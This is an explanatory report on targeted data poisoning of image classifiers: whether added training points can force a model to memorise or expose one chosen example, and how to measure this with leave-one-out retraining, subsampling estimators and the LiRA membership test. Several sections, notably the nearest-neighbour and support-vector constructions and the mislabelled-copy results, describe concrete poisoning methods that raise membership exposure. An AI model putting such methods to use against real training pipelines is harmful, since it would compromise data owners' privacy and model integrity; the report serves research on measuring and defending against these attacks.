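# Can data poisoning make a model memorise one chosen example without harming its accuracy elsewhere, and how to test it

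## Background: poisoned training data and memorised labels

Data poisoning means adding or altering training points to change how the trained model behaves. Memorisation, in the loose sense, means that a model gets a training example right only because that example was in its training data, and would have given a different answer if trained on the rest of the data alone. The question here is whether an adversary who can add points to a training set can determine the model's answer on one chosen example, the target, without changing its answers on anything else.

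### Classifiers, CIFAR-10 and random seeds

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In supervised learning, developers train it on a set of labelled inputs called the training set. If the classifier is a neural network, the training program first gives it random parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output. The program then runs through the training set many times and adjusts the parameters after each small batch to move the outputs towards the given labels. One full pass is called an epoch. After training, the developers measure test accuracy, which is the share of inputs the classifier labels correctly in a test set that was not used for training.

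Most controlled experiments on poisoning and memorisation use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as bird, cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a single poison point makes up 0.002% of the training set and 500 make up 1%. Researchers call this number or share the poison budget. The dataset's main attraction is that training on it takes little compute. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) needed only 16 seconds of processor time per network, so they could train 200,000 of them. However, many of the images have near-duplicates elsewhere in the training set, and Carlini and colleagues found 5,275 to remove. If a near-duplicate stays in the training set, leaving the original out changes the model little, which makes it hard to see what the original contributed.

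Training usually starts from random parameters, takes the examples in random order, and often crops or flips the pictures at random. A number called the random seed determines all these choices, so repeating training on the same data with a new seed produces a different network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small perturbations in the first phase of training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though the effect fades quickly as training continues.

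This hardly matters for overall accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. Average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, but this gap was due to luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set into two halves, the top quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

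Predictions on individual images can vary widely between training runs. One test image got its correct label in 36.2% of Jordan's runs and another in 60.7%, and whether a run got the first right had almost no bearing on whether it got the second right. If a single network trained on poisoned data mislabels the first image, that is not evidence that the poison worked, because nearly two thirds of the clean runs mislabel it too. A claim about poisoning has to concern the whole distribution of models that a dataset and a training procedure produce, comparing how often retrained models give the target a certain label with and without the poison.

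Test accuracy also can't show whether everything else stayed the same. One changed answer among 10,000 test images moves accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, a fifteenth of the ordinary spread between seeds. Other properties, such as certified robustness, can also vary widely while accuracy barely changes. Certified robustness rests on a proof that no small change to an input will alter the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that its standard deviation over ten seeds was 28.8%. An earlier study found a standard deviation of 0.1% for accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

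### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies poisoning by the adversary's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls "availability poisoning", degrades the model across the board, and developers can usually detect it because standard performance figures drop. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to associate a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture, with a particular label. It can affect any input, but someone has to add the trigger to that input first. Targeted poisoning, the kind relevant to this report, changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen examples without requiring anyone to alter those examples.

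Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the adversary controls the labels. An adversary who does can simply insert several points with the wrong label, which NIST treats as an effective targeted attack. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder case of clean-label poison, where the adversary subtly alters only the input and the label still looks correct to a human. For example, faint changes to the pixels of a picture labelled "dog" may bring it close, in the network's internal representation, to one particular picture of a bird. A network that fits the altered dog may then also label that bird "dog". The restriction to clean labels is realistic in some fields, such as NIST's example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file but antivirus software or some other outside process supplies the label.

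Adversaries can get their own data into training sets. Some very large image collections are essentially lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses lapse. Work cited in *SAGE* (2026) showed that, by buying expired domains, an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

In the usual targeted attack, the target is a test example that the model never trains on. The model therefore cannot have memorised the target in any ordinary sense, and any memorisation behind its answer must be of the poisoned training examples.

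### Why networks can memorise

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise outliers or poison points without much loss of performance on clean data. They state this as a general property and do not measure it. The classic evidence that deep networks can memorise comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

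"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) describes training standard networks on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one and all settings unchanged. A network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained without regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise), reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set. It scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Trained the same way on the true labels, it scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted images of pure random noise.

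Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of any n training points described by d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000 and d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, this is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than the networks in the experiment had. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. The evidence that ordinary training finds them comes from experiments, and there were exceptions. One of the older architectures, for example, failed to fit the random labels once the experimenters penalised large parameters.

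The philosophical paper *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still concludes from the experiment that the networks are not a simple class of models, even in effect, and yet do well on natural data.

Two things limit what this means for poisoning. First, mislabelling many examples harms accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted. An adversary who wants to preserve accuracy must therefore poison only a small share of the data. Second, fitting an example is not the same as memorising it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, criticise many papers for using "memorisation" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". The distinction doesn't matter for random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them, but a network may fit a correctly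 labelled picture of a cat because of what it learned from thousands of other cat pictures.

### Why memorising can be useful

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a good training procedure has to fit even isolated, odd examples. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare (a long tail), so a training set of n examples will contain some of them exactly once. Feldman assumes that a learner may not predict well on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example of it. If the lone example comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, fitting its label improves accuracy, because other members will turn up later. If it comes from a far rarer subpopulation, fitting it adds almost nothing.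 The learner cannot tell from a single example which case it is in, so it has to fit both kinds to get the benefit of the useful ones.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The ratio has a plain meaning. It is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that n draws have produced it exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, some 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them well ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

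The argument extends to wrong labels. When a mislabelled example is surrounded by many correctly labelled ones of its kind, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. But if the example is the only one of its kind, the learner has only the given label to go on. An adversary could in principle exploit this, because a learner that does well on long-tailed data must fit the labels of isolated examples, including any the adversary has planted. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that work in this tradition groups valid but atypical examples with noise, and they want training methods that separate the two. In Feldman's model, one example alone isn't enough to separate them, so such a method would need information from elsewhere.

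The theorem above is about an abstract model of data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the effect in real networks. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard datasets and estimated each example's self-influence, which is how much more often models predict its label when it is in the training set than when it is left out. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a self-influence of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

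That gap is modest, and the individual cases are better evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of one training and one test image from the same class in which the training image had high self-influence and raised the models' accuracy on the test image by an estimated 15 points or more. The pairs involved 1,462 different test images, and 1,298 of those had only one training image with an effect that large. In most pairs the two images look alike. So a single ordinary training point can shift a model's answer on a single other example, even if nobody designed it to. However, the training images in these natural cases all push the models towards the correct label, and nobody chose the test images in advance.

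### Membership inference, and why memorisation is relative

One way to find out what a model has memorised is to retrain thousands of models. Another is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training set. The true-positive rate is the share of training examples that the guesser calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of other examples that it calls members. Average success can mislead, because a method may do little better than chance on most examples and still identify a few with near certainty. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) makes the case for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) still follows this convention. For example, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, a true-positive rate of 1.5%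 at a false-positive rate of 0.01% means 150 correct identifications and one false alarm.

After measuring those rates on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues tried to reduce exposure by deleting the 5,000 most exposed images, mostly outliers unlike the rest of their class, and retraining. The true-positive rate on the remaining 45,000 was 0.6%. It should have been 0.1% if each image's exposure were a fixed property of that image, so some images that had been safe were now exposed. Deleting 5,000 random images had no such effect, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause. The researchers' explanation is that some inliers, images typical enough of their class to be safe, became outliers once the more extreme ones were gone.

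The effect was local. For ten of the newly exposed images, deleting 25 well-chosen training images produced more than half of the increase from deleting all 5,000. Replacing the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from a different dataset did not restore the protection, apparently because those pictures were not close enough to the exposed images. This also counts against the idea that a network has a fixed amount of memory that outliers use up.

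In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) conclude that how much a model memorises a given point is "relative", meaning that the rest of the training data can change it significantly, all else equal. Carlini and colleagues changed the rest of the data mainly by removing points, whereas a poisoner adds points and may be able to choose them with one target in mind.

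## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose an adversary adds points chosen with one target in mind, and the retrained models then treat the target differently. The statement that the poison "made the model memorise the target's label" could mean at least three things:

1. The implanting claim: the poison leads models to give the target a particular label, whether or not the target's own record is in the training data.
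2. The self-influence claim: the poison makes the models' answer on the target depend more heavily on the target's own record.
3. The membership claim: the poison makes it easier to guess, from a model's outputs, whether the target's record was in the training set.

The self-influence and membership claims only make sense if the target's record might be in the training set. The usual targeted attack targets a test example, so experiments with that attack can provide evidence only about the implanting claim.

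### Formulas for the three claims

Let D be the clean training data without the target, z the target's record (its input x and true label y), and P the poison. For any training set S, let p(c | S) be the probability, over random seeds, that a model trained on S gives x the label c. The implanting claim is about this quantity:

implanting effect = p(c | D + P) − p(c | D)

Here c is the label that the adversary chose before training. The second term subtracts the cases where a clean model would give the label c anyway. If the developers also train on z, both terms should include it, and the effect may be smaller because training on z makes the models more likely to predict y.

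Self-influence is Feldman's definition of label memorisation:

self-influence = p(y | D + z) − p(y | D)

Feldman counts a label as memorised when this difference exceeds some fixed threshold, such as 0.5. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture labelled "chair". Models trained on the picture can learn to predict "chair", but models trained without it would predict something else, so its self-influence is high. For an ordinary cat picture labelled "cat", both terms are near 1, so the self-influence is near 0, however confident the models are.

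With poison in the training data, the difference becomes p(y | D + P + z) − p(y | D + P). The self-influence claim is that this is larger than it was without poison:

change in self-influence = [p(y | D + P + z) − p(y | D + P)] − [p(y | D + z) − p(y | D)]

Rearranging the terms shows what an adversary has to do:

change in self-influence = [p(y | D + P + z) − p(y | D + z)] − [p(y | D + P) − p(y | D)]

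The first bracket is the poison's effect on models that train on the target, and the second is its effect on models that don't. Clean models nearly always predict the correct label of an ordinary target, whether or not they trained on it, so the first bracket can't be much above zero. The poison can therefore raise self-influence, and so make a model memorise the correct label in Feldman's sense, only by making models that don't train on the target get it wrong. An outlier that models get right only after training on it already has a self-influence near 1, so the poison can't raise it much.

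Cross-influence is the same kind of difference for two separate examples. If w is a training point other than the target, and S is a training set that contains it, then

cross-influence of w on the target = p(y | S) − p(y | S without w)

The look-alike pairs that Feldman and Zhang found in ImageNet had an estimated cross-influence of at least 0.15. The implanting effect has the same form as cross-influence, except that the adversary adds a set of points and picks the label. The effect of the set is not generally the sum of the individual poison points' cross-influences. For example, if any one of ten identical copies is enough to make the model predict the chosen label, removing a single copy changes nothing, so each has a cross-influence of zero.

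For the membership claim, a common score is the guesser's advantage, meaning the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, consider a guesser who feeds x to the model and answers "member" exactly when the model outputs y. The true-positive rate is then p(y | D + z), the false-positive rate is p(y | D), and the advantage is the target's self-influence. The best possible guesser does at least as well, so

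membership advantage ≥ self-influence

This remains true if the poison is in both training sets. So if a poison raises the target's self-influence to 0.8, some guesser has an advantage of at least 0.8. A guesser's advantage can also exceed the target's self-influence, because the guesser may be able to use more than the label, such as the model's confidence in each class.

Differential privacy can cap memorisation by limiting how much any one record changes the distribution of trained models. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a version of this guarantee in which swapping one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most η. Neither self-influence nor membership advantage can then exceed η, even when the training set is poisoned, because the guarantee covers every possible training set.

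Averages over the training set can't show whether a poison made the model memorise one chosen example. Feldman points out that the average self-influence equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) had already shown that the overall advantage of a simple membership guesser equals the same gap. If a poison raised one target's self-influence from 0 to 1 in a training set of 50,000, the average self-influence would rise by only 0.002 percentage points.

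### Certain of the label, but not because of the record

The easiest way to make models certain of the target's label is to add correctly labelled copies of the target. The models then answer y whether or not the original is in the training set, so recall of the label is high and self-influence is near zero. If the target was an outlier, the copies can lower its self-influence from near 1 to near 0. The implanting claim then holds, with y as the chosen label, but the self-influence claim is wrong about the direction of the change. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) calls this a bad strategy for an adversary who wants to infer membership, because the copies make it harder to tell whether the original was in the training set.

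In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured something similar with near-duplicates. They trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. The set contained 1,000 unique records and another 100 in five versions each, four of which had one token (a word or part of a word) of the answer replaced at random. Self-influence here means how much training on a record reduces the model's loss on it, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text.

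The average self-influence was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. Yet when Meeus and colleagues prompted the models with the questions, the answers were much closer to the originals for records with near-duplicates, with an average textual overlap score of 0.363, against 0.070 for unique records. A typical training set contained two or three of the five versions, so leaving one out made little difference to the models. Near-duplicates that occur naturally have the same effect. For one picture in CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found that a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681, while the picture's influence on itself was 0.6680. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) likewise found near-duplicates among the web documents with low self-influence, even in a dataset that had already been deduplicated.

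Meeus and colleagues conclude that self-influence can severely underestimate the risks of memorisation. Usynin and colleagues, in their survey, report the opposing argument that leave-one-out measures are suitable for finding memorised rare examples because they are insensitive to duplicates. Both positions seem right, but they answer different questions. Self-influence is not a reliable test of whether a model will reproduce an answer, but testing whether that answer depends on one particular record requires a measure that falls when other records supply the same answer.

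*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) uses a version of the definition for repeated records. This version compares a training set containing all k copies of a record with one where k fresh examples replace them. It would detect the effect of correct copies. But if the adversary added most of the copies, it would also count their effect as the target's own, so it's closer to a test of the implanting claim than of the self-influence claim.

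### Exposed, but with the same wrong label either way

With mislabelled copies, the membership claim can hold even when the self-influence claim fails. If the adversary adds enough copies of x with a wrong label y′, models output y′ whether or not they trained on z, so the adversary has implanted a label but the target's self-influence is zero. The original record may still affect the model's confidence. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a picture of a ship with 16 mislabelled copies, confidence in "ship" ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% when the original was in the training set and from 0% to 2.4% when it was not. Any value above 2.4% therefore revealed that the record was in the training set, even though the models had little confidence in the correct label in either case.

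The difference matters when a model reveals only its labels. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) report that on CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies per target raised the true-positive rate of a guesser with access to confidences from 16.2% to 91.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they combined the same poisoning strategy with an existing attack that sees only labels, that attack's true-positive rate fell from 1.1% to 0%. They attribute this to models often misclassifying the target whether or not they had trained on the original. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the poison had greatly increased memorisation if they measured only confidences, but not if they measured only labels.

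### A case where self-influence goes from 0 to 1

Tramèr and colleagues prove that poison can raise self-influence to its maximum for one kind of learner, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier stores its training set and gives each new input the majority label among the k stored points closest to it.

When k = 5 and the target lies deep inside a cluster of points labelled y, the five points nearest to x have the label y with or without the target's record, so the record's self-influence is 0. If the record also doesn't change the classifier's output on any other input, no guesser can infer its membership better than chance.

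The adversary now adds five points. Four are exact copies of x, two labelled y and two labelled y′. The fifth, x′, is also labelled y′ and is closer to x than any clean training point other than x itself.

If the target's record is in the training set, the five nearest points to x are the record itself and the four copies, and y wins by three votes to two. If the record is missing, x′ takes its place among the five and y′ wins by three votes to two. The classifier therefore gets the target right if and only if the target's record is in the training set. Self-influence is now 1, and anyone who queries x can infer membership with certainty.

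The adversary's four copies, some labelled correctly and some labelled y′, keep the rest of the cluster out of the vote, so the last place goes either to the target's record or to x′. If instead all four copies had the label y′ and there were no fifth point, removing the target's record would only make room for another member of the cluster, which also votes for y. The following table compares the options for the same target.

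| Poison points | Vote with the target's record | Vote without it | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–0 for y | 5–0 for y | 0 |
| Four copies labelled y | 5–0 for y | 5–0 for y | 0 |
| Four copies labelled y′ | 4–1 for y′ | 4–1 for y′ | 0 |
| Two copies labelled y, two labelled y′, and one close point labelled y′ | 3–2 for y | 3–2 for y′ | 1 |

The poison has little effect on other inputs. An input's label can change only if at least one poison point is among its five nearest neighbours, so where the training data are dense, only inputs very near x can be affected.

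Tramèr and colleagues have a similar proof for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. A single poison point can be enough. The adversary puts it just beyond the target and gives it the label of the opposite class. The boundary must pass between the two points if the target is in the training data, but otherwise it moves back past the target and misclassifies it. This works only if a flat boundary can separate the classes and the target lies on the outer edge of its own class. The effect is also less local than in the nearest-neighbour version, because a flat boundary can't bend around one point, and moving it changes the label of every input it passes over.

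These constructions prove that poison can raise self-influence from 0 to 1, and the nearest-neighbour one does so with five points and almost no side effects. They are not evidence that the same is possible in a neural network. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every record separately, involves no random seed, and can change its prediction because of a single vote. A network adjusts shared parameters in response to all its training data, and the result varies from run to run. Tramèr and colleagues think it unlikely that a network would show a specific behaviour if and only if one example was in its training set. The nearest-neighbour adversary also controls the labels and uses exact copies, which developers could find by looking for duplicates, so the proof does not apply to clean-label poison.

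### Selectivity

The original question also requires that the model's answers on everything else stay the same. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes target damage, the increase in error on the inputs the adversary wants to affect, from collateral damage, the increase in error on all the others. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, 126 poison points caused a 74% error rate on one group of similar images, while accuracy on the remaining images stayed close to the clean model's. A single target is the limiting case, where the group has one member.

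Collateral damage is a net figure, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If the poison makes models wrong on 50 test images and right on 50 others, collateral damage is zero although 100 answers have changed. It also ignores a change from one wrong label to another. A stricter measure compares the full distribution of labels for each input u:

shift(u) = ½ × Σ |Pr[f(u) = c | D + P] − Pr[f(u) = c | D]|, summed over all labels c

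The shift is 0 if the poison leaves the probability of every label unchanged, and 1 if the clean and poisoned models never give u the same label. For the implanting claim, a poison is more selective the larger the shift is at the target and the smaller it is everywhere else. Measuring the shift elsewhere requires both an average over ordinary test inputs and a separate check of the inputs most similar to the target, where the nearest-neighbour example suggests the changes will be concentrated.

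For the self-influence claim, the change at the target may not show up as a new label. In the nearest-neighbour example, a developer who trains on the target's record gets the correct label for it both before and after the poisoning, and the effect appears only in models trained without the record. Selectivity here means that the poison raises the target's self-influence without changing that of other training examples. For the membership claim, it means that the poison doesn't make other records easier or harder to identify. Neither kind of selectivity can be tested from labels alone. One reason to test for it is that Carlini and colleagues found that removing some records exposed others that had been safe, and adding records might have comparable effects.

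### Results that would confirm or refute each claim

In every case the experimenter has to choose the target and, for the implanting claim, the label before training. Otherwise they could choose from thousands of test images afterwards, and some will appear to confirm the claim by luck.

A result confirms the implanting claim if poisoned models give the target the chosen label more often than clean models do, by more than the variation between seeds can explain. If the two rates are the same, that poison has failed, even if the poisoned models often give the chosen label.

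Testing the self-influence claim requires four groups of models, trained on D, D + z, D + P and D + P + z. The claim holds if adding z raises accuracy on the target more in the poisoned groups than in the clean ones. For the label to count as memorised, the increase in the poisoned groups should also exceed a threshold such as Feldman's 0.5. Suppose clean models get the target right 98% of the time with z and 95% without it, and for poisoned models the figures are 90% and 20%. The poison has then raised self-influence from 0.03 to 0.70. If the poisoned figures are instead 5% and 2%, the poison has greatly reduced accuracy on the target, but self-influence is still 0.03 and the claim is false for that poison.

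The membership claim holds if a guesser does better with the poison than the best available guesser does without it, measured, for example, by advantage or by true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the guesser may have used the wrong method. Measured self-influence gives a lower bound on what the best guesser can achieve, and a privacy guarantee, if there is one, gives an upper bound.

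For all three claims, one successful poison shows that the effect is possible for that target, training procedure and poison budget. If a poison fails, that is evidence only against the method used to make it, and ruling out every other method would take a proof. The added condition "without changing anything else" is not met if the poison shifts the model's answers on other inputs by more than an equal number of harmless extra points would.

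## Measuring memorisation when the data is poisoned

### Leave-one-out retraining

The most reliable way to measure a target's self-influence is to train one group of models with the target's record and another without it, as the definition specifies. This requires no assumptions about how the network works, and the sampling error shrinks as each group gets more models.

The method is practical for measuring a single target example. With 50 models in each group, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 0.1, and a hundred training runs on CIFAR-10 take little compute. The method is considered impractical only because researchers usually want an estimate for every training example. Feldman and Zhang calculate that a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example, so getting σ below 0.1 for all 50,000 examples in a dataset would take millions of runs.

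Poison can still make the result misleading unless both poisoned groups contain all of P. A developer who suspects poisoning might delete the target along with some odd-looking points around it. If those points included correct copies of the target, models may now get the target wrong, and they will seem to have depended on the original record when they had actually depended on the copies.

### The subsampling estimator

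To measure every example at once, Feldman and Zhang leave out many examples at a time:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of its n examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For a given example, take the models whose subset contained it and compute the share that predict its label.
4. Compute the same share for the models whose subset did not contain it, and subtract.

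Suppose an experimenter trains 1,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training set. About 700 of them train on a particular picture, and 630 of those (90%) label it correctly. Of the 300 that don't train on it, 60 (20%) label it correctly. The picture's estimated self-influence is the difference between these rates, 0.70. The experimenter can reuse the same 1,000 models to estimate self-influence for every other picture in the training set. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on a test picture instead gives the training picture's cross-influence on that test picture.

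Feldman and Zhang prove a limit on the error:

expected squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. They used 70% subsets, with 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For 4,000 models the limit is about 0.0012, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.035.

The estimator differs slightly from leave-one-out retraining because it averages over smaller training sets, in which other examples are missing too. Suppose the data contain two identical copies of a picture, and models get it right if they have trained on at least one. Leaving out one copy changes nothing, so its self-influence is 0. But when models train on 70% subsets, 30% of those without the first copy also lack the second, so the estimate is 0.30.

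Poison makes this problem worse if the program samples the poison points along with everything else. The nearest-neighbour construction, for example, needs all five of its poison points, but only about 17% of the subsets (0.7⁵) would contain all five. The estimate would then describe a mixture of weakened poisons that no adversary used. Putting all of P into every training set and sampling only the clean data avoids this. Tramèr and colleagues did so with random halves of CIFAR-10. The poison then makes up a larger share of the training data, since eight points are 0.03% of 25,000 but 0.016% of 50,000. The result may therefore overstate what the same points would do in the full dataset.

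Keeping the poison the same in every model's training data also ensures that it can't account for a difference between models trained with the target and those trained without it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) states that one estimator based on this kind of comparison assumes training on any single instance has, on average, a negligible effect on any other. Poison points violate this assumption because adversaries choose them for their effect on other examples.

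A high estimate may also be partly due to chance. When Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 twice for influential pairs, using 2,000 models each time, about 82% of the pairs from each search also appeared in the other. An experimenter who picks a target because its estimate is high should therefore repeat the estimate on new models.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Both methods above use only the predicted label. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which uses the model's confidence in the true label, so it can detect effects too small to change the prediction. LiRA is a membership test, so its result is about whether one particular model was trained on the example. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes it as the main benchmark for newer tests.

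The tester first trains shadow models, which imitate the model under test, half of them with the target in their training data and half without. For each shadow model the tester takes the confidence p in the target's true label and rescales it to log(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 or 1, whereas the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. The tester fits one Gaussian to the models trained with the target and another to those trained without it, and then computes

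likelihood ratio = density of the observed value under the "with" curve / its density under the "without" curve

The tester guesses "member" if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the "with" curve has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the "without" curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A model with 97% confidence in the true label has a rescaled value of 3.48. The ratio is about 5, so this value is about five times as likely if the model trained on the target as if it did not.

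The original experiments used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, which took about six minutes each. A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without the target and checks whether the observed confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full version.

The same experiments show why researchers report results at low false-positive rates. A simpler test labels an example a member whenever the model's loss on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 model, this test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because models have a low loss on easy pictures whether or not they trained on them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple test identified no members, while LiRA identified 8.4%.

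With a single target, the false-positive rate is the share of models trained without it that are wrongly identified as having trained on it, and 64 such models are far too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. Tramèr and colleagues pooled results for 250 targets across 128 models, which gives about 16,000 cases of a model that did not train on a target. At a rate of 0.1%, about 16 of these cases would be false positives. The pooled rate is good evidence that a poisoning method works in general, but weaker evidence about any one target.

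### Why the shadow models need the same poison

Tramèr and colleagues added the poison to every shadow model's training set, to make the shadow models as similar as possible to the model under test. For their ship picture, models trained without poison had at least 99.98% confidence in "ship" (a rescaled value above 8.5), whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies in the data, a model that trained on the original might have 20% confidence (−1.4) and one that did not might have 1% (−4.6). The test can distinguish these cases with poisoned shadow models. With clean ones, it would probably make the same guess for both, because both values are so far below the clean curves that the ratio would depend mainly on which curve happened to be wider.

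Milder mismatches also weaken the test. In one experiment in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, the model under test was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models were trained on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The true-positive rate at low false-positive rates fell, even though a measure of average performance rose.

Even with matching data, LiRA's results can be unstable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the whole procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seeds. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001%, the test flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of pictures by exposure was steadier, with an average correlation of 0.835 between runs. So if LiRA flags a target in one poisoned run but not in one clean run, that is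 very weak evidence that the poison exposed it.

Jebreel and colleagues also found that LiRA is much less effective on models trained to avoid overconfidence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, stronger regularisation cut its true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7%, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet cut it to 0.5%. Test accuracy rose slightly with stronger regularisation and by about three percentage points with the ImageNet network. A low true-positive rate after poisoning may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the poison.

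The choice of threshold also affects the measured result. Many studies set it using the model under test and its known members, which a real adversary could not do. When Jebreel and colleagues instead set it from the shadow models and assumed that only 1% of candidates were members, the share of "member" guesses that were correct on the regularised models fell from 100% to 67%.

### Cheap substitutes

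Several methods try to estimate memorisation without retraining. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning, use calculus to approximate what would happen if a training point w were missing:

change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which describes how the loss on an example changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the parameters. Setting w to the target's record gives an estimate of its self-influence, measured by loss.

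The derivation assumes that the loss surface is bowl-shaped, with the trained model at the bottom, which is not true of deep networks. Usynin and colleagues cite several studies in which influence functions correlated poorly with leave-one-out values, apparently even more poorly in larger and deeper networks, and they recommend retraining whenever there is enough computing power. The formula is also meant for small changes around one trained model, but a poison that works may change the label the model predicts. It treats the effect of several points as the sum of their separate effects, which fails when any one of ten copies would be enough on its own.

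Feldman and Zhang tried a different shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained a full network once on all the data, kept its internal representation of each picture, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training examples with an estimated self-influence above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. Most of the memorisation was already in the representation, which the network had learned from every example, including those later left out of the subsets. A poisoning experiment that retrains only the last layer could miss memorisation for the same reason.

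Other substitutes track how each example behaves during ordinary training. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, 2023) use the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends when the input changes slightly. They estimate it from a few random perturbations of each picture and average it over the epochs. Pictures with high curvature tended to be rare or mislabelled, and the scores matched those Feldman and Zhang had published for clean datasets.

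Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose cumulative sample loss, which is simpler still. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) writes it as an average over the T epochs:

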